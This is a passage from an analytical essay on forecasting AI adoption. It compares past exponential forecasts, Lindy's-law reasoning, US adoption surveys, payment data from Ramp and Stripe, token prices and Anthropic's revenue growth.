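| 2000 | 37 million | 24,000 | 20,000–35,000 |

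The forecast of doubling every 100 days was at least four times too high after one year and more than a thousand times too high after four. An exponential with the right growth rate stayed within the estimated range throughout. The error was therefore in measuring the growth rate, which forecasters took from an unusual two-year spurt. A small difference in doubling time compounds into a very large difference in volume.

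Simple arithmetic could have exposed the mistake. Odlyzko calculated that doubling every three months from the end of 1994 would have multiplied internet traffic by almost 17 million in six years. Even with 500 million users, a generous count at the time, each would have needed about 1.5 million bits per second around the clock. Most people used modems that carried no more than 28,000 bits per second, and they were usually online for less than an hour a day.

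Staff at rivals of UUNet, one of the largest carriers, could see that its traffic could not be growing at the claimed rate, but they did not discuss this in public, according to *summary on Internet traffic growth myths*, a message to a mailing list of network operators. The forecast had financial consequences. Coffman and Odlyzko write in *Growth of the Internet* that the telecom crash of 2000 came when investors realised that capacity in place and under construction greatly exceeded demand. Coffman and Odlyzko still expected traffic to double every year for the rest of the decade. They disputed the growth rate others had used but accepted exponential forecasting.

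### Growth that stopped, and growth in the wrong quantity

Growth in internet traffic slowed but remained fast, while other trends have stopped altogether. Alexander gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engine, including propellers, turbojets and ramjets. Each generation improved until it reached its limits and a better one replaced it. Ramjets reached their limit at about 3,500 kilometres an hour, and the record has stood since because no government or company wanted to pay for a successor.

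For decades, an exponential forecast of airspeed would have looked sound, because a new kind of engine arrived whenever the old one reached its limit. Exponential forecasts of AI use similarly assume that new models will keep arriving. An engineer could have calculated the ramjet's top speed, but it was harder to forecast whether anyone would pay to fly faster.

Growth in nuclear power also slowed well short of any physical limit. World capacity grew very quickly in the 1970s and 1980s but has risen only slowly since. Construction costs climbed, demand for electricity grew less than planners had expected, and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned many voters against new plants. Extrapolating the growth of the 1970s to the present would have overestimated capacity many times over. Most of those causes lay outside the technology and could not have been predicted from the early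 growth rate.

Forecasters can also extend the right trend but apply it to the wrong quantity. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts based on METR's time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal use of AI. Extrapolation predicted that on September 1, 2026, the best model would have an 80% success rate on tasks 26.7 hours long. In OpenAI's data, the task length at that success rate was about 12 minutes, and in Google's it was about nine. The gap was smaller when Naam compared each company's models with the scores predicted for those models, but the forecasts were still 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. The original AI 2027 scenario, a widely read forecast of very rapid AI progress, was more than 110 times too high for both.

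Part of the gap comes from the kind of task, since benchmark tasks have clear goals and checkable answers, while work inside a company often has neither. Naam also responds to the objection that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible. If so, the internal figures understate what models can do, because no model could reach an 80% success rate if a quarter of the tasks had no solution. Impossible tasks don't as easily explain his finding that OpenAI's internal task length rose much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolations predicted. That finding covers four months at one company, about as much evidence as the failed plateau forecasts had.

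Firms decide whether to use AI based on how it performs in their own work, so the gap between benchmark and workplace performance matters for adoption forecasts. Neither METR's data nor the companies' records support treating METR's 3.6-month doubling as a forecast of business use.

### How long should an unexplained trend last?

Every exponential must end, but forecasters who predict the end usually do so too early. When nobody understands why a trend exists, Alexander proposes using Lindy's law, under which the trend will probably continue for about as long as it already has. He compares this to finding a geyser with a sign giving the time of its last eruption. Another eruption in the next hour is very unlikely if the last one was 100,000 years ago, but quite likely if it was ten minutes ago.

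The mathematics is short. Suppose a trend has lasted *a* years and an observer has come upon it at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The trend will last at least *t* more years only if that fraction is no greater than a/(a + t), so

P(at least t more years) = a/(a + t)

If the chance that something of age a lasts at least t more years is a/(a + t), its median remaining life equals its age. Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which makes it seven years old. Its chance of lasting at least two more years is then 7/9, or 78%, and its chance of ending sooner is 22%, the figure Alexander gives.

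That 22% depends on the exact form of the rule. Alexander says that the trend should last another seven years "on average", but under this formula seven years is the median remaining life, and the average is infinite because a few trends last extremely long. A distribution in the same family with an average remaining life of seven years gives a 40% chance that the trend ends within two years.

The rule would have helped with several of the forecasts above. METR's trend was about seven years old when the Pennsylvania researchers said it had ended, and the rule gives only a 10% chance that a trend of that age would end within the next nine months. The rule also applies to plateaus, and it justifies little confidence in new ones. Ramp's flat line was one month old, so its chance of lasting another eleven months was one in twelve.

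The rule fits internet traffic less well. At the end of 1996 the spurt in traffic was two years old, so under the rule it had an even chance of lasting until the end of 1998. It ended almost at once. One such case cannot refute a probabilistic rule. But in 2000, more than three years after the spurt had ended, the business press was still repeating the claim that traffic doubled every 100 days. Anyone who applied the rule then, counting from 1995, would have expected about five more years of that growth. The rule applies only to a trend that is still running, and establishing that takes current data.

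Alexander's rule also needs a starting date, and for METR's series the choice makes a large difference. Between 2019 and 2025, task length doubled a little less than twice a year. In November 2026 it was doubling every 3.6 months, which multiplies it by ten in a year instead of by about four. The rule predicts when a trend will change shape, and a speed-up is such a change. If the faster pace is only two years old, the rule gives it a 50% chance of changing within another two years, compared with 22% for the seven-year trend. A forecaster who cares whether AI will keep improving at all can reasonably count from 2019, but one who relies on the current doubling time should count from the speed-up.

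The assumption of a random moment is also doubtful, because people write about a trend when it has become striking, which may be late in its life. The formula further assumes that a trend becomes less likely to end in any given year as it gets older. If the risk were the same every year, a trend's age would help predict how long it had left only by indicating the size of that risk. An epidemic's growth becomes more likely to end as it gets older, because each month of growth leaves fewer people who could still catch the disease.

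Adoption is like the epidemic in this respect. Generative AI has been spreading among American firms for almost four years, counting from ChatGPT's launch, so Alexander's rule gives slightly better than even odds that constant percentage growth will last another three and a half years. The actual chance is zero, because at that pace the Census share would reach 100% by spring 2030. Alexander describes his rule as a default for people who know nothing about the process, but here the limit is known.

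The rule is therefore most useful for quantities whose limits nobody knows, such as task length, spending and tokens. Alexander argues that people who expect AI capabilities to stop short of some level should either present a model of what will stop them or explain why they reject the default. It is reasonable to ask the same of anyone who extends an exponential. Crowe's forecast of a fibre shortage would have failed this test, because most internet users' modems could not have carried the traffic.

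## What surveys show about the share of people and firms using AI

Any forecast of AI adoption depends mostly on the current adoption rate and how fast it is rising. Most of the evidence for the United States comes from three surveys, whose estimates for late 2025 range from 18% to 78%.

### Three American surveys

The firm figures quoted so far come from the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey. The bureau draws a sample of 1.2 million employer businesses each year and contacts 200,000 of them every two weeks, so each firm receives the survey about once every twelve weeks. The survey has included questions about AI since September 2023. According to Allen, about 20,000 firms replied to each round in late 2025, and 10 to 11% of respondents did not know whether their firm used AI.

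The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run the Real-Time Population Survey, which has asked people about generative AI every quarter since August 2024. About 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64 answer each round online (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026, *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*). They come from a commercial panel of some 15 million volunteers, who receive part of a $5.50 fee for each completed survey. People who join such a panel may well use AI more than others. To limit this bias, the economists set quotas and weight the answers to match the government's main labour survey. The weighted results also agree with official data on matters the weights do not cover, such as earnings.

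About 1,000 senior executives answer the Atlanta Fed's Survey of Business Uncertainty each month. Staff check their identities and do not pay them. Yotzov and colleagues consider this a strength, because paid online surveys of executives can attract impostors, who by one estimate made up as much as 80% of respondents.

| | Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Real-Time Population Survey | Survey of Business Uncertainty |
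|---|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Firms with employees | Adults aged 18 to 64 | Senior executives |
| What counts as use | AI in any business function in the past two weeks | Generative AI for one's job | Any item on a list of AI technologies |
| Late 2025 result | 18% of firms | 41% of workers | 78% of employment |

### Why the estimates run from 18% to 78%

Some of the gap arises because the Census figure counts every firm equally, while the Atlanta Fed's weights firms by employment. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, so the Census figure mostly reflects very small businesses. Firms with 250 or more employees are 0.9% of the total but employ 56% of the workforce, so they count for much more in the Atlanta Fed's figure.

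Allen considers such differences the most important reason for the gap. But *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that weighting firms by employment raises the Census figure only to 32%, so weighting explains about 14 of the gap's 60 percentage points.

The other 46 percentage points must come from differences in the questions and in who answers them. The Census Bureau asks firms one yes-or-no question about whether they used AI in the past two weeks. The Atlanta Fed gives executives a checklist that includes text generation, image processing, robotics and autonomous vehicles, and counts the firm if they tick anything. A checklist reminds people of uses they might forget, and this one also counts a warehouse with robots as an AI user. If only large language models count, the Atlanta Fed's figure falls to 54%.

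Allen suggests that firms may still read the Census question as asking about substantial use, because the bureau first worded it that way, and that executives may feel pressure to report AI use. Firms that do not know whether they use AI cannot account for much of the gap, because the Census figure would still be below 30% even if all of them did.

A survey of workers suggests that the Census Bureau's figures for firms are too low. In the winter of 2025–26, firms employing 41% of the workforce told the bureau that their workers used AI for work tasks. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers said they used generative AI for work. Both figures can be right only if nearly everyone at those firms uses AI, because the Census figure includes a firm's whole staff even if only one of them uses it. The Census sample leaves out self-employed people without staff, but that is unlikely to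 explain the discrepancy.

The Census Bureau's own survey of households supports the workers' answers. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* reports that 55% of workers said in March 2026 that they had used AI for at least one of 11 job tasks, and that 70% of those had used it in the previous week, which is 38 to 39% of all workers. The Real-Time Population Survey's weekly figure for spring 2026 was 39.2%, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. The people who answer for firms probably do not know how many of their colleagues use a chatbot, or do not count that as the business using AI.

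Allen recommends the Census survey for the share of firms that have adopted AI, the Real-Time Population Survey for the share of workers who use it, and the Atlanta Fed's figure as an upper bound on how many people have access to AI at work.

### Two breaks in the Census series

The Census Bureau has changed its AI question twice. The first change, in November 2025, broadened the question from using AI to produce goods or services to using it in any business function. The earlier wording excluded simple tasks such as drafting emails, according to the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) reports that, averaged over four surveys, the adoption rate rose from about 10% to about 18%, and the share of firms expecting to use AI within six months rose from 14% to 21%.

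Allen found a jump of 47% in professional services and 159% in manufacturing, so no single multiplier can join the old series to the new one. The jump also includes some real growth because the wording change coincided with a gap in the data left by the 2025 government shutdown.

The second change took effect on October 19, 2026. Executive Order 14434 had directed federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", and the bureau now asks whether a firm used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". The examples changed too, according to Willison's comparison of the questionnaires. The new list omits machine learning and voice recognition, and includes generative tools for marketing, product design and coding, as well as forecasting and pricing software.

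These edits could raise or lower the result. Some owners may answer no because they don't consider their spelling checker or chatbot "super intelligence". Others may see marketing or pricing on the list and realise that they do use AI.

The bureau scheduled the first results under the new wording for November 5. Newsroom America's *Census Bureau Releases New Business Trends and Outlook Survey Data* (2026) reports a further release on November 19 but gives no AI figure from it. Kent Applied cautiously starts a separate line on its chart where the wording changes. The full sample takes twelve weeks to survey, so no firm will answer the new question twice before January 2027, and a reliable growth rate will take longer.

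### Projecting the Census figures

The broad question about "Artificial Intelligence" therefore produced only 46 weeks of usable data, over which the share rose from 17.3% to 24.6%. Constant growth of 49% a year fits this rise and would reach 100% in spring 2030. A logistic curve with a 100% ceiling, whose log-odds rise by 0.50 a year, fits equally well but would reach 50% around the start of 2029 and 90% in spring 2033. Two data points are too few to show which forecast is better. The forecasts will be easier to tell apart in October 2028, when constant growth implies 55% and the logistic curve 47%.

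Under the survey's old wording, *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that 3.7% of firms used AI in producing goods or services in September 2023. Allen's growth figures imply that the share was about 5.7% a year later and 9.6% in September 2025. Under the broader wording, the bureau's figure was 19.8% for the survey ending on May 3, 2026.

| Period | Wording | Adoption rate | Growth, annual rate | Rise in log-odds, annual rate |
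|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to September 2024 | Goods or services | 3.7% to 5.7% | 54% | 0.45 |
| September 2024 to September 2025 | Goods or services | 5.7% to 9.6% | 68% | 0.56 |
| November 2025 to May 2026 | Any function | 17.3% to 19.8% | 34% | 0.36 |
| May to October 2026 | Any function | 19.8% to 24.6% | 67% | 0.66 |

Both the fourth and last columns vary. The fourth would be constant under exponential growth, and the last would be constant under a logistic curve with a 100% ceiling. If the log-odds had risen by 0.50 a year throughout, percentage growth would have slowed gradually from 62% a year to 46%. The actual growth rates vary by much more than that, so a slowdown caused by a ceiling can't be distinguished from the other variation.

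The faster growth after May 2026 is probably real. The gain rose from 2.5 points to 4.8, while sampling error at these levels, with 20,000 replies, is about half a percentage point either way and somewhat more once the bureau weights the answers. But the bureau also replaces its sample once a year, and a new set of firms can change the measured level by itself. If growth did accelerate, persuasion by earlier adopters at a constant rate cannot be the whole explanation, because Young proved that such persuasion never makes the log-odds of adoption rise faster. Better models and falling prices could explain the acceleration.

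The forecasts also depend on the period used to measure growth. Constant growth reaches 100% in mid-2029 at the May to October pace and in mid-2031 at the previous winter's pace. The logistic curve reaches 50% in mid-2028 at the first pace and in late 2029 at the second.

### Log-odds among workers and adults

The Real-Time Population Survey offers a better test because it has nine rounds and covers shares near 50%, where a logistic curve with a 100% ceiling should be bending away from an exponential. The figures up to May 2026 are from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall*, and those for August 2026 are from Harvard University's *GenAI Adoption Tracker*.

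| Survey | Workers using generative AI for work | Log-odds | All adults aged 18 to 64 using it | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 33.3% | −0.70 | 44.6% | −0.22 |
| November 2024 | 31.0% | −0.80 | 46.3% | −0.15 |
| February 2025 | 32.7% | −0.72 | 48.0% | −0.08 |
| May 2025 | 35.1% | −0.62 | 51.9% | 0.07 |
| August 2025 | 37.4% | −0.52 | 54.5% | 0.18 |
| November 2025 | 40.7% | −0.38 | 55.9% | 0.24 |
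| February 2026 | 43.4% | −0.27 | 57.9% | 0.32 |
| May 2026 | 45.2% | −0.19 | 61.8% | 0.48 |
| August 2026 | 40.5% | −0.38 | 60.8% | 0.44 |

Up to May 2026 the adult series behaved much like a logistic curve with a 100% ceiling. Its log-odds rose at 0.40 a year from August 2024 to August 2025 and at the same pace over the next nine months, while percentage growth in the share slowed from 22% a year to 18%. The log-odds of worker adoption rose by 0.42 both in the year to November 2025 and in the year to May 2026.

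August 2026 broke both patterns. Suppose a forecaster had extended the growth between November 2024 and November 2025.

| | Constant growth | Logistic, 100% ceiling | Survey result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, May 2026 | 61.4% | 60.6% | 61.8% |
| Adults, August 2026 | 64.4% | 62.9% | 60.8% |
| Workers, May 2026 | 46.7% | 45.9% | 45.2% |
| Workers, August 2026 | 50.0% | 48.6% | 40.5% |

The logistic curve was closer in three of the four cases, but the margin was never more than 1.5 points. For workers in August, both forecasts were at least eight points too high.

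About 3,500 workers answer each round, so a fall of 4.7 points between two rounds is roughly twice what sampling error would explain. The summer holidays are not a good explanation either, since adoption was higher in August 2024 than in the following November and did not dip in August 2025. Some workers may have stopped using AI. Others may use it inside office software and no longer think of it as generative AI. Self-reports can miss this kind of use, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*. The lab also notes that a separate survey by Hartley and colleagues found a fall in work use, while Gallup found an increase.

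Changes in survey method can affect adoption estimates as much as changes in behaviour. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) first estimated that 39% of adults used generative AI in August 2024. Their current series gives 44.6% for the same month, a revision larger than the fall in worker adoption two years later.

The August result also shows that this series is a poor basis for estimating a ceiling. A logistic curve through the adult figures for November 2024, August 2025 and May 2026 levels off at 84%, while one through the three August figures levels off at 67%.

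Evidence about who does not use AI suggests that the ceiling on adoption among workers is well above today's level. Bick and colleagues asked workers which tasks they perform and which of those they do with AI. In four out of five occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but in only one out of six do more than 70% use it. AI use therefore varies widely among people with the same job, and age, education and sex explain little of the variation. Workers who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, which fits the idea that people must first learn what it is good for. If so, many current non-users have jobs in which AI would help, and they may adopt it later. But the data do not rule out that they tried it and found it was not worth the trouble.

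### Compared with the computer and the internet

Bick, Blandin and Deming compare technologies at equal ages, counting from the first mass-market product. The journal version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* reports that workers took up generative AI faster than the personal computer, and that among all adults its lead over both the computer and the internet was even larger. According to the tracker, generative AI reached about 44% of workers in a third of the time the computer took. ChatGPT was a little over three years old when the share in the survey passed 43% in February 2026, which implies that the computer took about ten years.

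Most of that lead dates from generative AI's first two years. The share of American homes with internet access rose from 18% in 1997 to 42% in 2000. Its log-odds rose by 0.40 a year, the same rate as for generative AI use among adults between August 2024 and May 2026. Homes and individuals are different units, but on this evidence generative AI started much faster than the internet and then spread at about the same speed. A curve fitted to the whole period since ChatGPT's launch would therefore overestimate the current pace.

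The comparison also favours AI because its users, like those of household technologies, already had the equipment and often paid nothing. The speed of adoption in the first two years is therefore weak evidence of how quickly firms will pay for AI or reorganise their work to use it.

### Hours and frequency of use

AI assisted 4.1% of all American work hours in the third quarter of 2024 and 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog. In a 40-hour week, 6.3% is about two and a half hours, averaged over users and non-users. The share was 5.3% in the August 2026 survey. These figures are based on respondents' rough estimates from memory, and Bick, Blandin and Deming published a range of 1% to 7% for late 2024.

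Workers' total AI-assisted hours rose by 54% between summer 2024 and spring 2026, mainly because more workers started using AI. The share of workers using AI rose by 36% and hours per user rose by 13%, which multiply to give the 54% increase.

Workers also report that AI saves them time equal to 2.1% of all work hours. Executives spend less time using AI. Yotzov and colleagues found that US executives averaged 1.7 hours a week. The average for British executives rose from 0.9 to 1.4 hours in less than a year.

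Daily use is much rarer than occasional use. The share of American workers using generative AI at work every day rose from 9% to 12% in the year to November 2025. In the Census household survey of March 2026, 24% of those who use AI at work, or about 13% of all workers, used it daily.

Polls of the whole adult population show faster growth in 2026. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled in six months* reports that the share using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March to 19% in August. Ipsos conducts the polls with a panel recruited at random by postal address and removes anyone who claims to use an AI service that does not exist. The October round had a sample of 2,015, according to Epoch AI's *Polling on AI usage* (2026). If the earlier rounds were about as large, sampling error cannot account for an 11-point rise. A Pew Research Center poll, reported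 by Good Morning America, found that 24% of adults used chatbots daily and that 49% had ever used one, up from 33% in 2024. The 49% figure is below the Real-Time Population Survey's partly because Pew includes people over 64.

Frequent use seems to have more than doubled while the share of adults using AI at all stayed near 61%. Different organisations ran the polls and worded their questions differently, so the contrast needs confirmation. If it holds, a forecaster who watched only the adoption rate in 2026 would have concluded that AI use was levelling off when it was still growing quickly.

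### What firms expected and what followed

The Census Bureau also asks firms whether they expect to use AI in the next six months. Their answers have been good short-term forecasts, if slightly low. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% expected to use AI within six months, and by the end of June about 9% did. In December 2025, 21% expected to. If adoption rose steadily between the May and October surveys, it was about 21% in mid-June 2026, as forecast.

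Firms' forecasts were less accurate in the following half-year. Between December and May, the share of firms expecting to use AI within six months stayed between 20% and 23%. Adoption then sped up over the summer and had already reached 24.6% by October 4. Extending the trend from November to May would have been no more accurate, because constant growth and a logistic curve with a 100% ceiling both gave about 22% for early October.

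The total can be accurate even when many firms' answers are wrong, because a firm that planned to adopt AI and did not cancels out one that adopted without planning to. Matching totals therefore do not prove that individual firms can predict their own adoption.

The Atlanta Fed and its partners ask executives to look further ahead. In the winter of 2025–26, 69% of the firms that Yotzov and colleagues surveyed in four countries used AI, and 75% expected to within three years. In the latest round, conducted in seven countries from May to July 2026, a net 4% of firms expected to start using AI over the next three years, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. In most of these countries, led by the United States, Britain and Germany, executives expected fewer firms to use generative AI.

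Taken literally, these answers put the ceiling only a little above the present level. Executives' forecasts of their own firms' sales and employment a year ahead have been close to what happened, but they have long experience of forecasting sales, and AI changes faster than most things they plan for. In Britain, the only one of the four countries with an earlier survey, the share of firms using AI rose from 61% to 71% in about nine months, a larger gain than executives in the four countries expected over the next three years. The forecast fall in generative AI may come partly from the checklist, if some executives tick only the technologies they plan to add, not those they already have.

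## What payments, revenue and computing use show

Payment records and company accounts measure how much firms spend on AI, which adoption surveys usually leave out. They also help explain how AI use can grow exponentially after the share of users has levelled off. For any group of firms,

spending = number of firms × adoption rate × spending per adopter

tokens = spending ÷ average price per token

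Suppose half of all firms pay for AI and the number of payers grows by 5% a year. If each payer spends 40% more every year while the price of a token halves, total spending grows by 47% a year and token use nearly triples. Even if no more firms adopted AI, token use would still multiply by 2.8 each year. That growth would slow only if budgets rose or prices fell more slowly, and an adoption curve cannot predict either.

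Kharazian reports that AI spending by Ramp's customers rose 1.65% from September to October 2026, while the average price per million tokens fell 21%. The customers therefore bought about 29% more tokens (1.0165 / 0.79 ≈ 1.29). The share of customers paying for AI rose by about one point to 56.8%, which is nearly 2% more payers if the customer base stayed the same. Average spending per payer was therefore roughly flat, and the lower price accounts for nearly all the growth in tokens.

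The 29% is approximate because the spending and price figures cover different purchases. The spending figure covers all Ramp customers and includes fixed-price subscriptions. The price figure comes only from customers who track their token bills with a separate Ramp product, and Ramp cautions that this group does not represent all AI spending on its platform. Among these customers, spending rose 8.9% and token volume 37.1% between the weeks ending September 25 and October 23.

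The smaller group's figures are also erratic. Its changing mix of suppliers implies that spending on Anthropic's models rose by about 28% in those four weeks and spending on OpenAI's fell by about 14%. Kharazian's monthly figures show token spending rising on both, by 0.5% and 2.1% respectively. Either way, token use grew much faster than spending. Over a year, growth of 29% a month would multiply token use by 21, while growth of 1.65% a month would raise spending by 22%.

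### What Ramp's records cover

Ramp sees the card and invoice payments of more than 85,000 American businesses, and its software reads the line items on their receipts and bills. Ramp counts a firm as an adopter in any month the firm pays for an AI product. This avoids the faulty memories and ambiguous questions of surveys, but it misses free tools and staff who use personal accounts, so Ramp thinks it probably underestimates adoption. Free use can be valuable. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) estimates that by early 2026 American consumers were getting $172 billion a year in value from generative AI beyond what they paid for it, 54% more than a year earlier.

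In Ramp's account of its data, Kharazian writes that its customers are larger and more "high-growth and tech-forward" than the average American firm, although software startups make up less than 10% of them. He argues that other businesses will eventually learn from these firms, so trends among them show where business is going. That assumes slower firms will follow the same curve later. Several of Griliches's corn regions did not, and levelled off far below Iowa's 100%.

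In June 2026, Ramp began to track spending per employee and revised how it attributes payments to AI suppliers. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* explained the change of focus by stating that the share of businesses using AI was "rapidly approaching 100%", but Ramp's own measure of that share was then only a little over half. If the log-odds of the share keep rising by about 0.5 a year, it will not reach 90% until 2030.

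Growth in the share has slowed. The share rose from 35% to 50.4% in the year to March 2026, an increase of 44%, according to Ramp's *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off and up* (2026). Under the new method, it rose from 43.8% to 55.9% in the year to September, an increase of 28%. The log-odds rose by 0.64 in the first period and 0.49 in the second, whereas on a logistic curve with a 100% ceiling they would rise by the same amount each year. The change of method may explain some of the slowdown, and a ceiling below 100% would produce the same pattern.

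### A few firms do most of the spending

The typical paying firm on Ramp spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October. The median was $801 among the top 10% of payers and about $10,200 among the top 1%, over 600 times the typical firm's figure. Kharazian reports that 1% of businesses generate 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue, mostly for software engineering.

The adoption rate therefore has little effect on total volume. Suppose the top 1% means 1% of paying firms, and every Ramp customer that pays nothing today began to spend as much as the average payer outside that group. The number of payers would rise by 76%, but total spending by only about 15%. If the top 1% doubled their spending and nobody else changed theirs, total spending would rise by 80%.

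Such concentration makes volume forecasts fragile. Kharazian describes the heaviest spenders as largely venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services, so a change in the funding climate could affect most of them at once. According to 许's *AI交易裂缝扩大*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the investment firm Coatue co-led a $30 billion funding round for Anthropic and helped to lead a $2.3 billion round for the maker of the coding tool Cursor, which buys tokens from Anthropic.

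Spending at the top grew very quickly before it slowed. Ramp's *The tokenmaxxing comedown* reports that businesses' average monthly spending on tokens rose 13-fold between January 2025 and January 2026. Uber then used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, and its president, Andrew Macdonald, said it was hard to connect the rising bills with better service for customers. Median spending per employee in the top 1% rose 37%, from $7,449 in the figures Ramp published in June to $10,200 in those published five months later. At a 13-fold annual rate, it would have nearly tripled over those five months.

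The monthly figures for these firms are not reliable enough to date a peak. In September, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reported that spending by the top 1% had fallen 9.7%, from $7,976 per employee in July to $7,205 in August. Kharazian warned that the figures could change as late transactions arrived, and by late October Ramp had raised the August figure to $8,568, above the original July figure. July may have gone up too, since SaaStr's *The Top 1% of AI Spenders Stalled in Q3* (2026) still gave it as the peak in early November. Late transactions tend to raise the figures for the most recent months, so a first estimate can show a decline that later disappears.

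How far spending per firm can rise depends partly on whether AI works only when people do. *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data* (Stevens 2026) examines the days on which businesses use tokens. AI agents working around the clock would use about 14% of their tokens on Sundays. The actual share fell from 9.8% at the end of 2025 to 6.3% in the third quarter of 2026, about the same as the Sunday share of card payments. Ramp's economists conclude that employees still start and supervise most AI use. The decline could also mean that ordinary offices, which close at weekends, now account for more of the total. Either way, token use is still tied to staff hours, although each hour can involve many more tokens than before.

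### Falling prices

The average price Ramp customers paid per million tokens fell from $1.15 in March 2026, the year's peak, to $0.68 in early September. In the week ending October 23, the average for OpenAI and Anthropic was $0.56. Both companies cut their prices over the summer. Firms also moved work to cheaper models, and some made these the default for all staff. Frontier models' share of tokens fell from a peak of 53% in August to 45% by early September.

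A token is not a constant unit of work. When a firm moves a task from a frontier model to a cheaper one, its token count can stay the same while its bill falls. Comparing models of equal ability avoids this problem. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices did for any earlier transformative technology.

AI companies hope that cheaper tokens will raise total spending, an effect that economists call the Jevons paradox. This happens only if token use grows by a larger factor than the price falls. After a 21% price cut, customers must buy 27% more tokens to keep spending level. In October they bought about 29% more, so spending hardly grew. Token use had to double between March and late October to offset the fall in price from $1.15 to $0.56.

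Wallstreetcn cites a Goldman Sachs estimate of September 25 that token use had risen about 18-fold since December, though demand for frontier models, which earn the highest margins, had grown only half as fast. The estimate relies partly on data from OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models, and its users may not resemble the wider market. Kharazian found that Ramp customers' spending on tokens barely grew in August and September. Torsten Sløk of Apollo, who called a plateau too early in 2025, argues from Ramp's data that demand for computing may be unlimited only when computing is nearly free.

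Fortune (2026) contrasts this evidence with the "two exponentials" that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, expects to drive demand for computing, namely more complex models and more people and agents using them. New models have not brought lasting price rises. Both exponentials could continue while revenue grows slowly, because revenue also depends on price.

### Payments to AI businesses

*Introducing the Stripe AI Index* (Tedeschi, 2026) describes a weekly index from Stripe, an online payment processor, that tracks payments to nearly 20,000 businesses whose main product depends on AI. Businesses that merely use AI are excluded, and no single company can count for more than 5% of the total. Payments rose 103% in the year to November 8. Over the last 13 weeks of that period, they grew at an annual rate of about 80%, down from 140% a few months earlier, so the doubling time lengthened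 from about nine and a half months to 14.

Slower growth at existing businesses is one explanation. Henry Zhang, who commented on the post, suggested another, that the index also reacts to firms entering and leaving. Each week Stripe calculates two ratios of this week's payments to last week's. The first covers businesses that were active last week, counting any that disappeared as zero this week. The second covers businesses active this week, counting newcomers as zero last week. The index moves by the geometric mean of the two ratios.

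Suppose ten firms received $10 each last week. This week one has closed, the other nine have each received 2% more, and a new firm has received $10. The first ratio is 91.8/100 and the second is 101.8/90, so the index rises by 1.9%. Without the new firm, the second ratio would be 91.8/90 and the index would fall by 3.2%, although the surviving firms grew just as fast. A drop in the number of new AI businesses could therefore look like a slowdown in demand.

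Stripe also publishes a median index, which includes only firms with payments in both weeks and so largely avoids this problem. It rose 41% over the year, and Tedeschi reports that the typical firm's growth was consistent throughout 2026. That fits both Zhang's explanation and a slowdown confined to large AI businesses, which affect the main index much more than the median. Stripe would have to publish the growth of continuing firms separately to settle the question. Payments to AI businesses are still growing about three times as fast as payments to other software companies, which rose 33%.

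### Revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic's accounts are the best evidence on revenue because the company has filed to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run* (Ehsan, 2026) takes its figures from the amended filing of November 10. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, about 12 times the $1.38 billion of a year earlier. The filing also gives a run rate, the annual revenue that recent sales would produce if they continued. Anthropic multiplies its usage fees for the past 28 days by 13 and its monthly subscription fees by 12, so one strong month can raise the figure substantially.

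| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Growth | Same growth over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 to Q2 2026 | $1.38 billion to $11.56 billion a quarter | 8.4-fold | 17-fold |
| Q2 to Q3 2026 | $11.56 billion to $16.96 billion a quarter | 47% | 4.6-fold |
| October 2026 | Run rate of $71 billion to $81 billion | 14% | about fivefold |

The exponential forecast for 2026 has done well. Amodei's revenue figures, which rose about tenfold a year to $9 to $10 billion for 2025, must be year-end run rates, since Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was only $1.38 billion. Another tenfold rise would bring the run rate to $90 to $100 billion at the end of 2026. Reaching that range from $81 billion at the end of October would take growth of 5 to 11% a month, less than October's 14%. The more cautious fivefold path that Amodei considered would have brought it to about $50 billion.

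The quarterly figures give less support to the same forecast for 2027, because most of the year's growth came before July. Tenfold growth from October 2026 would bring the run rate to $810 billion by October 2027, while growth at the latest quarter's pace, 4.6-fold a year, would bring it to about $370 billion. Anthropic warns in the filing that growth in its run rate will slow, possibly sharply.

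The number of Anthropic customers paying at least $100,000 rose almost exactly as fast as the company's revenue, from more than 950 in the third quarter of 2025 to more than 11,900 a year later, or about 12.5-fold. The increase partly reflects heavier use rather than new adopters, because existing customers also enter the group when their bills pass $100,000. Revenue from the biggest accounts grew fastest. Wallstreetcn cites an estimate by the data firm YipitData that Anthropic's top 1% of customers provided 46% of its revenue in August, up from 25% a year earlier.

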